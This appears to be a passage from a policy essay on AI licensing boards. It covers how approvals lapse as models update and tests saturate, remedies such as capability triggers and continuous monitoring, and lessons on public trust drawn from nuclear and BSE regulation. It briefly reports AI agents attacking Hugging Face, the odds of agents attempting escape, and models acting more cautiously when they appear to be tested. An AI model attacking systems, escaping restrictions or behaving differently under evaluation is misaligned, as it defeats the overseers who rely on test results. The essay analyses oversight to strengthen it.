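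Running many copies together can also create risks that a test of one copy would miss. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to escape its restrictions on any task. A tester who watches it do 100 tasks will probably see no attempt. If a developer runs 1,200 such agents and each does ten tasks, the chance of at least one attempt is about 70 per cent. This figure assumes the agents act independently, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages.

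Some changes to a model don't matter, and overseers would waste time if they repeated a full review after every one. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on its earlier finding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It judged that the new model was such an increment, with no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances are what a model has the means to do, such as running code or sending email. A licensing board could adopt a similar test, but it would need to compare each update with the last version it fully examined. If it compared each version only with the one before, it could approve ten small updates in a row without reviewing their combined effect.

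A refusal can go out of date too, for example when a foreign developer publishes a model as capable as the one the board refused. Only the refused developer has much reason to point this out, so the board should review its refusals as well as its licences.

### Tests that stop discriminating

Even if a system stays the same, the test behind its approval may stop being useful. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch had corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the tier clearly can no longer distinguish the best models, because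 a slightly better model and a vastly better one would both score close to 100 per cent.

A safety test can saturate in the same way as a set of mathematics problems. Suppose a board asks for extra safeguards whenever a model can complete more than 20 per cent of a set of simulated hacking tasks. Once every new model completes nearly all of them, the test still shows that extra safeguards are necessary, but no longer shows whether last year's safeguards are strong enough for this year's model. The board then needs harder tasks, or it could concentrate on attacking the safeguards directly.

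Writing harder tasks takes time, and METR, which specialises in this work, is finding it difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR warns on its time-horizon page that, because of limited capacity, it may measure a new model late or not at all.

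Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer ones. If he is right, a good test result could become weaker evidence over time even if the questions and scores stayed the same.

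### Overseers who understand less than the developer

An overseer must know enough to recognise a bad answer, though it needn't know everything the developer knows. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. For example, a team can't audit the training of a model if none of its members understand how the developer does it. This requirement is demanding because a developer can create a new specialism faster than a public body can recruit for it.

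Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government assume the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. The paper is mainly about a future superintelligent AI that holds public authority. But Rost thinks part of the argument also applies to people who oversee AI, if the gap between them and the systems grows faster than their ability to interpret those systems.

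Rost uses central banks to illustrate what would go wrong. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint somebody else. Weakness in one check leaves the others intact because legislators, with help from economists, can judge the bank's work. If they lost that ability, all the checks would weaken together, because legislators could not understand the bank's published reasons, tell whether the governor's answers made sense or know when to replace him.

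Overseers who use AI to judge AI could have this problem much sooner. Suppose a licensing board, an auditor and a court's expert each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all depend on the same AI model to read the evidence, and it overlooks the fault 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it 20 per cent of the time, so the three apparent checks would protect the public no better than one. Using models from different developers would help, though models trained on similar data may miss the same faults.

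Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack access to a system's reasoning or the tools to interpret it, from incomprehensibility, where they could not follow the reasoning even with full access. His example of opacity is COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult it, with warnings about its limits, even though its developer kept the method secret. Disclosure would have solved much of that problem because the method was simple enough for people to understand, but it would not help with reasoning that no human could follow.

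Overseers' trouble with frontier models today seems to be mostly opacity. For example, investigators could read the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged, but there were far too many of them. The people who run AI companies can also tell overseers what they tested and why. Rost's argument would apply more strongly if a developer's own engineers stopped understanding how their AI systems designed the next model, because nobody could then give a board an explanation worth checking, even if the board hired those engineers.

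### What lapses along with the approval

When people call an approval out of date, they may mean that the certificate, the standard behind it or the approving body's right to decide has lapsed. Only the last of these is a loss of legitimacy.

Suppose a board certifies a hospital's AI model in January. In June the developer gives the model control of the hospital's prescribing software, so the certificate no longer covers what the hospital is using. This doesn't discredit the board, which can examine the updated system and issue another certificate.

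By the following January, every model on the market passes the board's test, including some with obvious faults. The standard has lapsed, and any certificate issued under it will mean very little. The board can still keep its right to decide if it announces the problem, stops issuing certificates and writes a better test. Doing so would also show the integrity that Buchanan and Keohane require of an institution.

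By Raz's standard, the board loses its right to decide once it no longer judges better than the companies it oversees. It also loses that right if it knows its test is worthless but keeps issuing certificates to avoid embarrassment. In either case, it keeps its legal authority until the legislature acts.

A body whose certificates and standards keep going out of date will eventually provide little benefit. If a board takes 18 months to adopt a test and models outgrow such a test in 14, the test will be useless before the board can apply it. One late test is forgivable, but a board whose tests are always late is no longer doing the job that justified its powers.

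If a board loses its right to decide, that right doesn't pass to the developer. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know more than others may therefore rule them. The legislature should rebuild the board, replace it or narrow its mandate. For example, a board that could no longer assess a frontier model might still be able to check whether a developer had kept its promises about monitoring.

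### Expiry dates and capability triggers

A fixed expiry date is the simplest remedy, but frequent renewals require more staff. If a board oversees 20 models and each review takes one tester three months, annual reviews require five testers and reviews every four months require 15. If each decision takes 90 days, the board will also spend most of each four-month licence deciding whether to renew it.

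An overworked board may start renewing licences automatically. Developers with unchanged models could also fairly complain that they have to prove the same thing again just because other companies have made progress. A longer licence term with a brief annual check would be reasonable if the developer has frozen the model and its uses have not changed.

A law could instead require fresh approval when a model's capability passes a threshold. This would direct reviews to where they are most useful, but it depends on accurate measurement. METR's best estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, a gap equal to about nine months of growth if time horizons double every four months. A three-hour threshold would have fallen well inside the range, so nobody could have said with confidence whether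 the model had crossed it.

A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much depends on who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic also seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

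Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster, which is a serious reason to keep them from the public but not from a regulator.

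A developer that decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold has a reason to say no, and it could delay the test that would show otherwise. A licensing law should give that decision to the board and require tests at set times. If competent evaluators disagree, the board should treat the threshold as crossed, because an unnecessary review usually does less harm than a missed one.

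### Continuous monitoring

Continuous monitoring avoids the gaps between reviews. A board might receive incident reports, run automated tests every night on the version customers are using, and keep inspectors at the developer's offices. The board would still need people to read the results. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving the auditor none.

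Monitoring also finds some problems too late. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to know anyone is watching, which would help with models that recognise testers. Steinhardt objects that randomly sampling people's interactions with a model won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, so a board would need to sample ordinary use and test for dangers that have not yet appeared.

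Users of AI systems might reasonably object, since a board that monitored a popular chatbot could learn about their illnesses, politics and marriages. The board should need a court order to pass such information to the police. Inspectors who spend years inside a company may also come to see things as its staff do. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating inspectors would help, though each new one would take months to learn the company's systems.

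### Broad standards and changes approved in advance

A legislature could specify an outcome, such as keeping the risk of serious cyberattacks "reasonably low", and leave the board to decide what that requires as models change. The statute would then go out of date more slowly. But developers would have trouble predicting what the board wanted, and the public would have trouble telling whether it applied the standard fairly.

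Montana tried something similar on its roads. From 1995 the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on many highways, and drivers had to go at a reasonable and prudent speed. In 1998 Montana's Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles per hour, because the law was too vague to tell him that this was illegal. The state brought back numerical limits the next year.

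An AI board with a broad standard would exercise the same kind of discretion as the Montana police. It could limit the problem by publishing its current interpretation, with tests and pass marks, and by giving notice and reasons when it changed them. In an emergency, it might have to act first and publish its reasons within days. The pass marks would still go out of date, but the board could replace them without waiting for a new statute.

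The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device before they happen. Since December 2022, US law has let the device's maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software reads X-rays might retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the software stayed at least as accurate.

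Such plans suit software with a narrow purpose, because its maker can list the likely changes and agree on a measure of success. Frontier developers often cannot predict what further training will enable a model to do, so approving a plan broad enough to cover the next version would amount to approving that version unseen. They could more sensibly use a plan for limited changes, such as updating a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

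These plans move some decisions from the regulator to the company, which has to judge whether each change falls within its plan. A developer under pressure to launch may interpret the plan broadly. A board could deal with this by publishing the plans, requiring a public log of every change and re-examining a random sample of them.

### Slower development

The remedies described so far try to speed up the overseers. Slowing development would instead give overseers more time. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, growth between annual audits would fall from a factor of 8 to 2.8. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

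A slowdown would delay the benefits of better models for some people, including patients waiting for new treatments. Countries and companies that refused to slow down might also gain an advantage over those that did. A voluntary slowdown would be hard to verify, because a developer can keep improving models that it doesn't release. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its public releases alone would have been a misleading measure of its pace.

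A slowdown that developers arranged among themselves would have little democratic authority. A few executives would decide how long everyone else must wait, and an agreement between competitors might also break competition law. But the same executives currently decide how fast to go, and voters have had hardly more say in that. A legislature would have a better claim to set the pace because voters could remove its members.

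A rule could tie deployment to what overseers have already examined. A developer could not deploy a model more than, say, twice as capable as the most capable one the board had fully reviewed. The rule would depend on the same uncertain measurements as a capability trigger, and an underfunded board would hold back the whole industry. But developers would have a reason to want a competent board with enough staff, although some would probably find it cheaper to lobby for a weaker rule.

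## How public acceptance is measured, lost and rebuilt

A licensing board that held back a popular AI model would need people willing to accept a decision they disliked. The political scientist David Easton called this willingness diffuse support, and in 1965 compared it to a reservoir of goodwill. He contrasted it with specific support, satisfaction with what an institution has done lately. A hospital manager who praises a board for approving her favourite model shows only specific support. If she still thinks the board should exist after it bans the model, she has diffuse support too.

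### Measuring diffuse support

Pollsters usually ask whether people have confidence in an institution or approve of its work, and the answers tend to reflect its recent decisions. In July 2025 Gallup found that 39 per cent of Americans approved of how the Supreme Court was doing its job, including 75 per cent of Republicans and 11 per cent of Democrats.

The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira instead ask whether people would weaken or abolish the institution. One of their questions is whether it might be better to do away with the Supreme Court if it started making many decisions that most people disagreed with. Another is whether the Court should lose some of its right to decide controversial issues. With Lester Spence, they used such questions after the Court stopped the Florida recount in 2000, which settled the presidential election. They found little sign that the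 ruling had damaged the Court's diffuse support, although many Democrats thought the decision was wrong.

Critics doubt that the two kinds of support are so separate. In 2013 Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston reported that people who saw the Supreme Court as ideologically distant from themselves were more willing to curb its powers. Gibson later found that the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion had reduced diffuse support as well. It is also easy to tell a pollster that the Court should survive, since hardly anyone expects it to be abolished. A legislature could abolish an AI board by an ordinary vote, so the same question about a board would be a more realistic test.

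### Does fair procedure help?

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for decades that people accept decisions they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard those authorities as legitimate, even when Tyler controlled for whether they got the result they wanted. Fair treatment included a chance to tell their side, neutral decisions and politeness.

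Interviews like these cannot prove that fair treatment caused the acceptance. A driver may remember an officer as fair because she avoided a fine. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues addressed this problem in an experiment in Queensland, Australia, where police ran 60 roadside breath-testing operations. In a randomly chosen half, officers followed a script that explained the purpose of the test, invited questions and thanked the driver. Almost everyone passes such a test, so the outcome was nearly the same in both groups. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. But only about 13 per cent of the roughly 21,000 drivers who received a questionnaire returned it. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, trust did not improve and on some measures got worse.

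This research is also hard to apply to AI because Tyler's respondents had met a police officer or a judge, whereas hardly anyone outside the industry will appear before an AI board. In 1989 Gibson found that thinking the Supreme Court's procedures were fair did little to make people accept a ruling they disliked, perhaps because most knew little about those procedures. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that fair procedure worked indirectly, by making the Court seem legitimate. Even if they were right, a board's hearings can increase acceptance only among people who hear about them.

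The psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that fair treatment can make people accept outcomes that are bad for them. A licensing board could hold courteous public hearings and then license whatever the largest developer wanted. Its public approval ratings might rise, but it would have no better moral claim to be obeyed.

### Wanting AI tested

The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 77 per cent of Californians wanted government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. The question combined the two requirements, so some respondents may have cared mainly about one. Jefferson Public Radio dates a similar Carnegie figure to spring 2026, but the survey Carnegie published was carried out in summer 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

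Measured support for AI oversight depends on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. It was highest when respondents chose between mandatory standards and no regulation. The institute campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, but it published its weaker results as well as its stronger ones. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89 per cent supported independent review before deployment. The published answers to that question include no "not sure", which probably raised the figure.

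Support also depends on who would do the testing. In the AI Policy Institute's survey (2026), 72 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans backed mandatory safety testing before release. Support for national security tests by government experts was lower, at 65 per cent among Republicans and 56 per cent among Democrats. The gap between the parties may be due to the tests' different purpose or to the fact that a Republican was president. Distrust of the president doesn't always have much effect, though. The Institute for Family Studies found that 79 per cent of Kamala Harris voters supported safety testing even if the White House did it.

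### Trusting the tester

People prefer independent experts to both governments and companies as overseers of AI. In a Gallup survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48 per cent wanted the government to do so and 37 per cent wanted each company to do so (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that people most trusted independent experts to regulate AI.

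People who want experts to test AI may not trust them to make decisions about it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 43 per cent trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the highest share for any group, ahead of the federal government (20 per cent), state and local government (19 per cent) and AI companies (15 per cent). Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but the results do not favour AI companies. In the same survey, 47 per cent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three ways to ensure that AI serves humanity, while 29 per cent chose independent watchdogs with real power. People may therefore be more willing to rely on courts than on a new board, at least before they know what the board would do.

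The answers also depend on the options people choose from. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes a Harvard poll in which 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. A hypothetical bipartisan agency is easier to support than a real one whose head the president has chosen. Similarly, an "independent expert" in a survey has no client and no history. None of these questions described an audit firm that the developer chooses and pays, as California's SB 813 provides, so the high figures for independent experts may not apply to such a firm.

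Confidence in the existing institutions is low. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, though Republicans were divided. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies. AI companies do worse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in their leaders. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes a December 2025 poll for an advocacy group in which 18 per cent of Republicans, 9 per cent of independents and 8 per cent of Democrats trusted companies to give safety enough priority.

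Figures from other countries are older. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 49 per cent of Americans and 45 per cent of Britons were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 70 per cent of Indians and 86 per cent of people in China. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster.

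### Accepting the verdict

Verasight came closest to asking about acceptance. On 18 and 19 June 2026, while the Commerce Department's order was keeping Claude Fable 5 off the market, it asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. On safety disputes in general, 49 per cent thought the government should have the final say even if AI companies disagreed, and 15 per cent thought the companies should.

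A person can believe that the government should overrule Anthropic and still be furious when the government takes away a model she uses. None of these surveys seems to have measured whether people would accept a verdict they thought was wrong. A pollster could adapt Gibson and Caldeira's method by asking regular users of a model to imagine that a board had found it unsafe and that they disagreed. The pollster could then ask whether they would want the legislature to overrule the board, reduce its powers or leave it alone. If the pollster asked half of them about a ban and the other half about an approval, the difference would show how far their support for the board depended on its decision.

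| Attitude | Survey | Sample and dates | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting tests | Klaus and colleagues | 1,601 California adults, 27 June–24 July 2025 | Whether government should require safety tests and a plan to prevent harm | 77% agreed, 57% strongly |
| Wanting tests | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
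| Wanting standards | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Choosing a tester | Vigers and Lall | US adults, 25 April–5 May 2025 | Who should test AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Trusting a decision-maker | Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, 1 November–11 December 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
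| Choosing who prevails | Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Who should have the final say in safety disputes | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |

### Do audits and seals raise trust?

Few experiments have tested whether an outside assessment makes people trust an AI system more, and their results are mixed. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The following year, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues reported that trust seals generally made no difference, but that people who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the system more. This suggests that a new auditor can't increase trust in a model much until people trust the auditor.

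KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that more adults are open to AI in health care if a human does the final review. An audit of the whole system might not reassure patients in the same way, because it does not check each decision.

All these studies measure first impressions. To learn whether public acceptance of an auditor lasts, researchers would have to track people's views after the auditor had cleared a model that later caused harm. Nobody can ethically arrange that, so the best evidence comes from institutions that lost the public's trust and tried to recover it.

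### Nuclear power in the United States

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of neglecting safety for the sake of promotion. In 1972 long public hearings began on reactors' emergency cooling systems, and some of the commission's own experts said there that they doubted the systems would work as claimed. In October 1974 Congress split the agency. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and another body took over research and development.

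The NRC kept most of the old regulatory staff and many of their habits. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. That October, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook had survived the split and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It also criticised the industry for assuming that a plant was safe if it complied with the regulations.

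In December 1979 the power companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a selfish reason to make it strict, because another accident at one company's plant could have closed everyone's. INPO sent teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site, graded it, and told chief executives how they compared with their peers. The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance.

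INPO faced its hardest test at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, which the NRC shut down in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had complained about the plant for years. In early 1988 INPO's president told the owner's board of directors that the company's top management was at fault, and the two most senior executives soon left. Joseph Rees argued in his 1994 history of INPO that it could put such pressure on companies partly because the NRC backed it and could close a reactor.

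Plants did become more reliable. By the industry's count, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. But the public couldn't see INPO's grades, which were confidential so that staff would speak frankly, and its opinion of nuclear power did not track the plants' reliability. In 1975 a Harris poll found 63 per cent of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants, but by the 1980s most were opposed. Gallup later found 62 per cent in favour of nuclear energy in 2010, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. These polls measure support for the technology rather than for its regulators, and the swings since 2010 probably had more to do with energy prices and climate change than with inspection.

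The repair was also incomplete. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that revealed the hole, and the agency's inspector general concluded that the cost of an earlier shutdown had influenced the decision.

### BSE and the Food Standards Agency

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was also supposed to both help farmers and protect consumers. Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The ministry took some sensible precautions, including banning cattle brains and spinal cords from human food, but it firmly told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 the minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

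On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. An official inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because officials had believed the risk was remote. But it also found that officials had been so anxious to prevent a panic that they gave more reassurance than the evidence justified, and that people felt betrayed when the government announced the probable link.

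The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000. It answered to Parliament through health ministers rather than the agriculture ministry, and it could publish its advice to ministers. Its first chair, John Krebs, was a zoologist from outside the food industry. Many of its officials came from the departments it replaced, but they worked for a board that met in public and had a duty to protect consumers.

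The FSA also talked about risk differently. In its first years it told people that BSE might in theory have spread to sheep, that nobody knew whether it had, and that it was not advising anyone to stop eating lamb. This was riskier in the short term than a minister's reassurance, but the agency would not have had to retract a promise if scientists had later found the disease in sheep.

In the FSA's own surveys in the early 2020s, roughly three-quarters of people who knew something about the agency said they trusted it to do its job. That is much higher than any figure for AI, although an agency's own survey of people who already know about it tends to give a favourable result. Nobody had asked the same question about the ministry before 1996, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Beef sales fell by about 40 per cent immediately after the announcement but had recovered much of that loss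 before the FSA opened, so people evidently went back to eating beef for reasons other than the new agency, such as lower prices, the slaughter of older cattle and the passage of time.

### What the repairs had in common

| Change | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975 | INPO, 1979 | Food Standards Agency, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion and regulation | Congress separated them | The industry runs it | Parliament separated them |
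| Openness | A 1976 law opened most of its meetings | Grades stay confidential | Board met in public from the start |
| People | Mostly the old regulatory staff | New inspectors, many with experience of running plants | New chair and board, many of the old officials |
| Sanctions | Could close plants; Congress allowed larger fines in 1980 | Pressure from other companies, and higher insurance costs | Existing food law, plus the right to publish its advice |
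| Evidence of repair | Weak before 1979, better afterwards | Fewer unplanned shutdowns | High trust in its own later surveys |

Separating promotion from regulation seems to be a good start, although it did not prevent Three Mile Island. The US government has not done this for AI. The Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order, also promotes American exports. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a centre in the same department would license the independent verification organisations. California has a similar conflict because its budget now depends on taxes from AI companies.

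INPO's record suggests that safety and public acceptance may need different institutions. AI developers could probably learn a lot from confidential inspections by one another's engineers. But a body that ran these inspections would give outsiders no reason to trust the industry, and it would be weaker than INPO unless a regulator could shut a developer down. A public board would have to hold that power and explain the oversight to outsiders.

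The FSA's candour about sheep is the easiest lesson to apply. A board that clears a model could say which attacks its testers tried, what they could not test, and what would change its decision. This would alarm some people, and developers would prefer the word "safe". But frontier models change quickly and the tests for them are poor, so a board that promised safety would probably have to retract the promise sooner than the agriculture ministry did.

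These are only two industries, both well known, so they are a poor sample of the agencies that have lost the public's trust. Historians may have overlooked other agencies that separated their functions and opened their meetings but did not regain trust. In both cases several things changed at once, so it is impossible to say how much each change helped.

Both repairs also had plenty of time. A reactor that opened in 1975 was much the same machine ten years later, so INPO's inspectors could return to it and see whether it had improved. The FSA opened four years after the announcement about BSE, and cattle did not change in that time. A discredited AI board would have to win back trust while judging models very different from the one it had misjudged.
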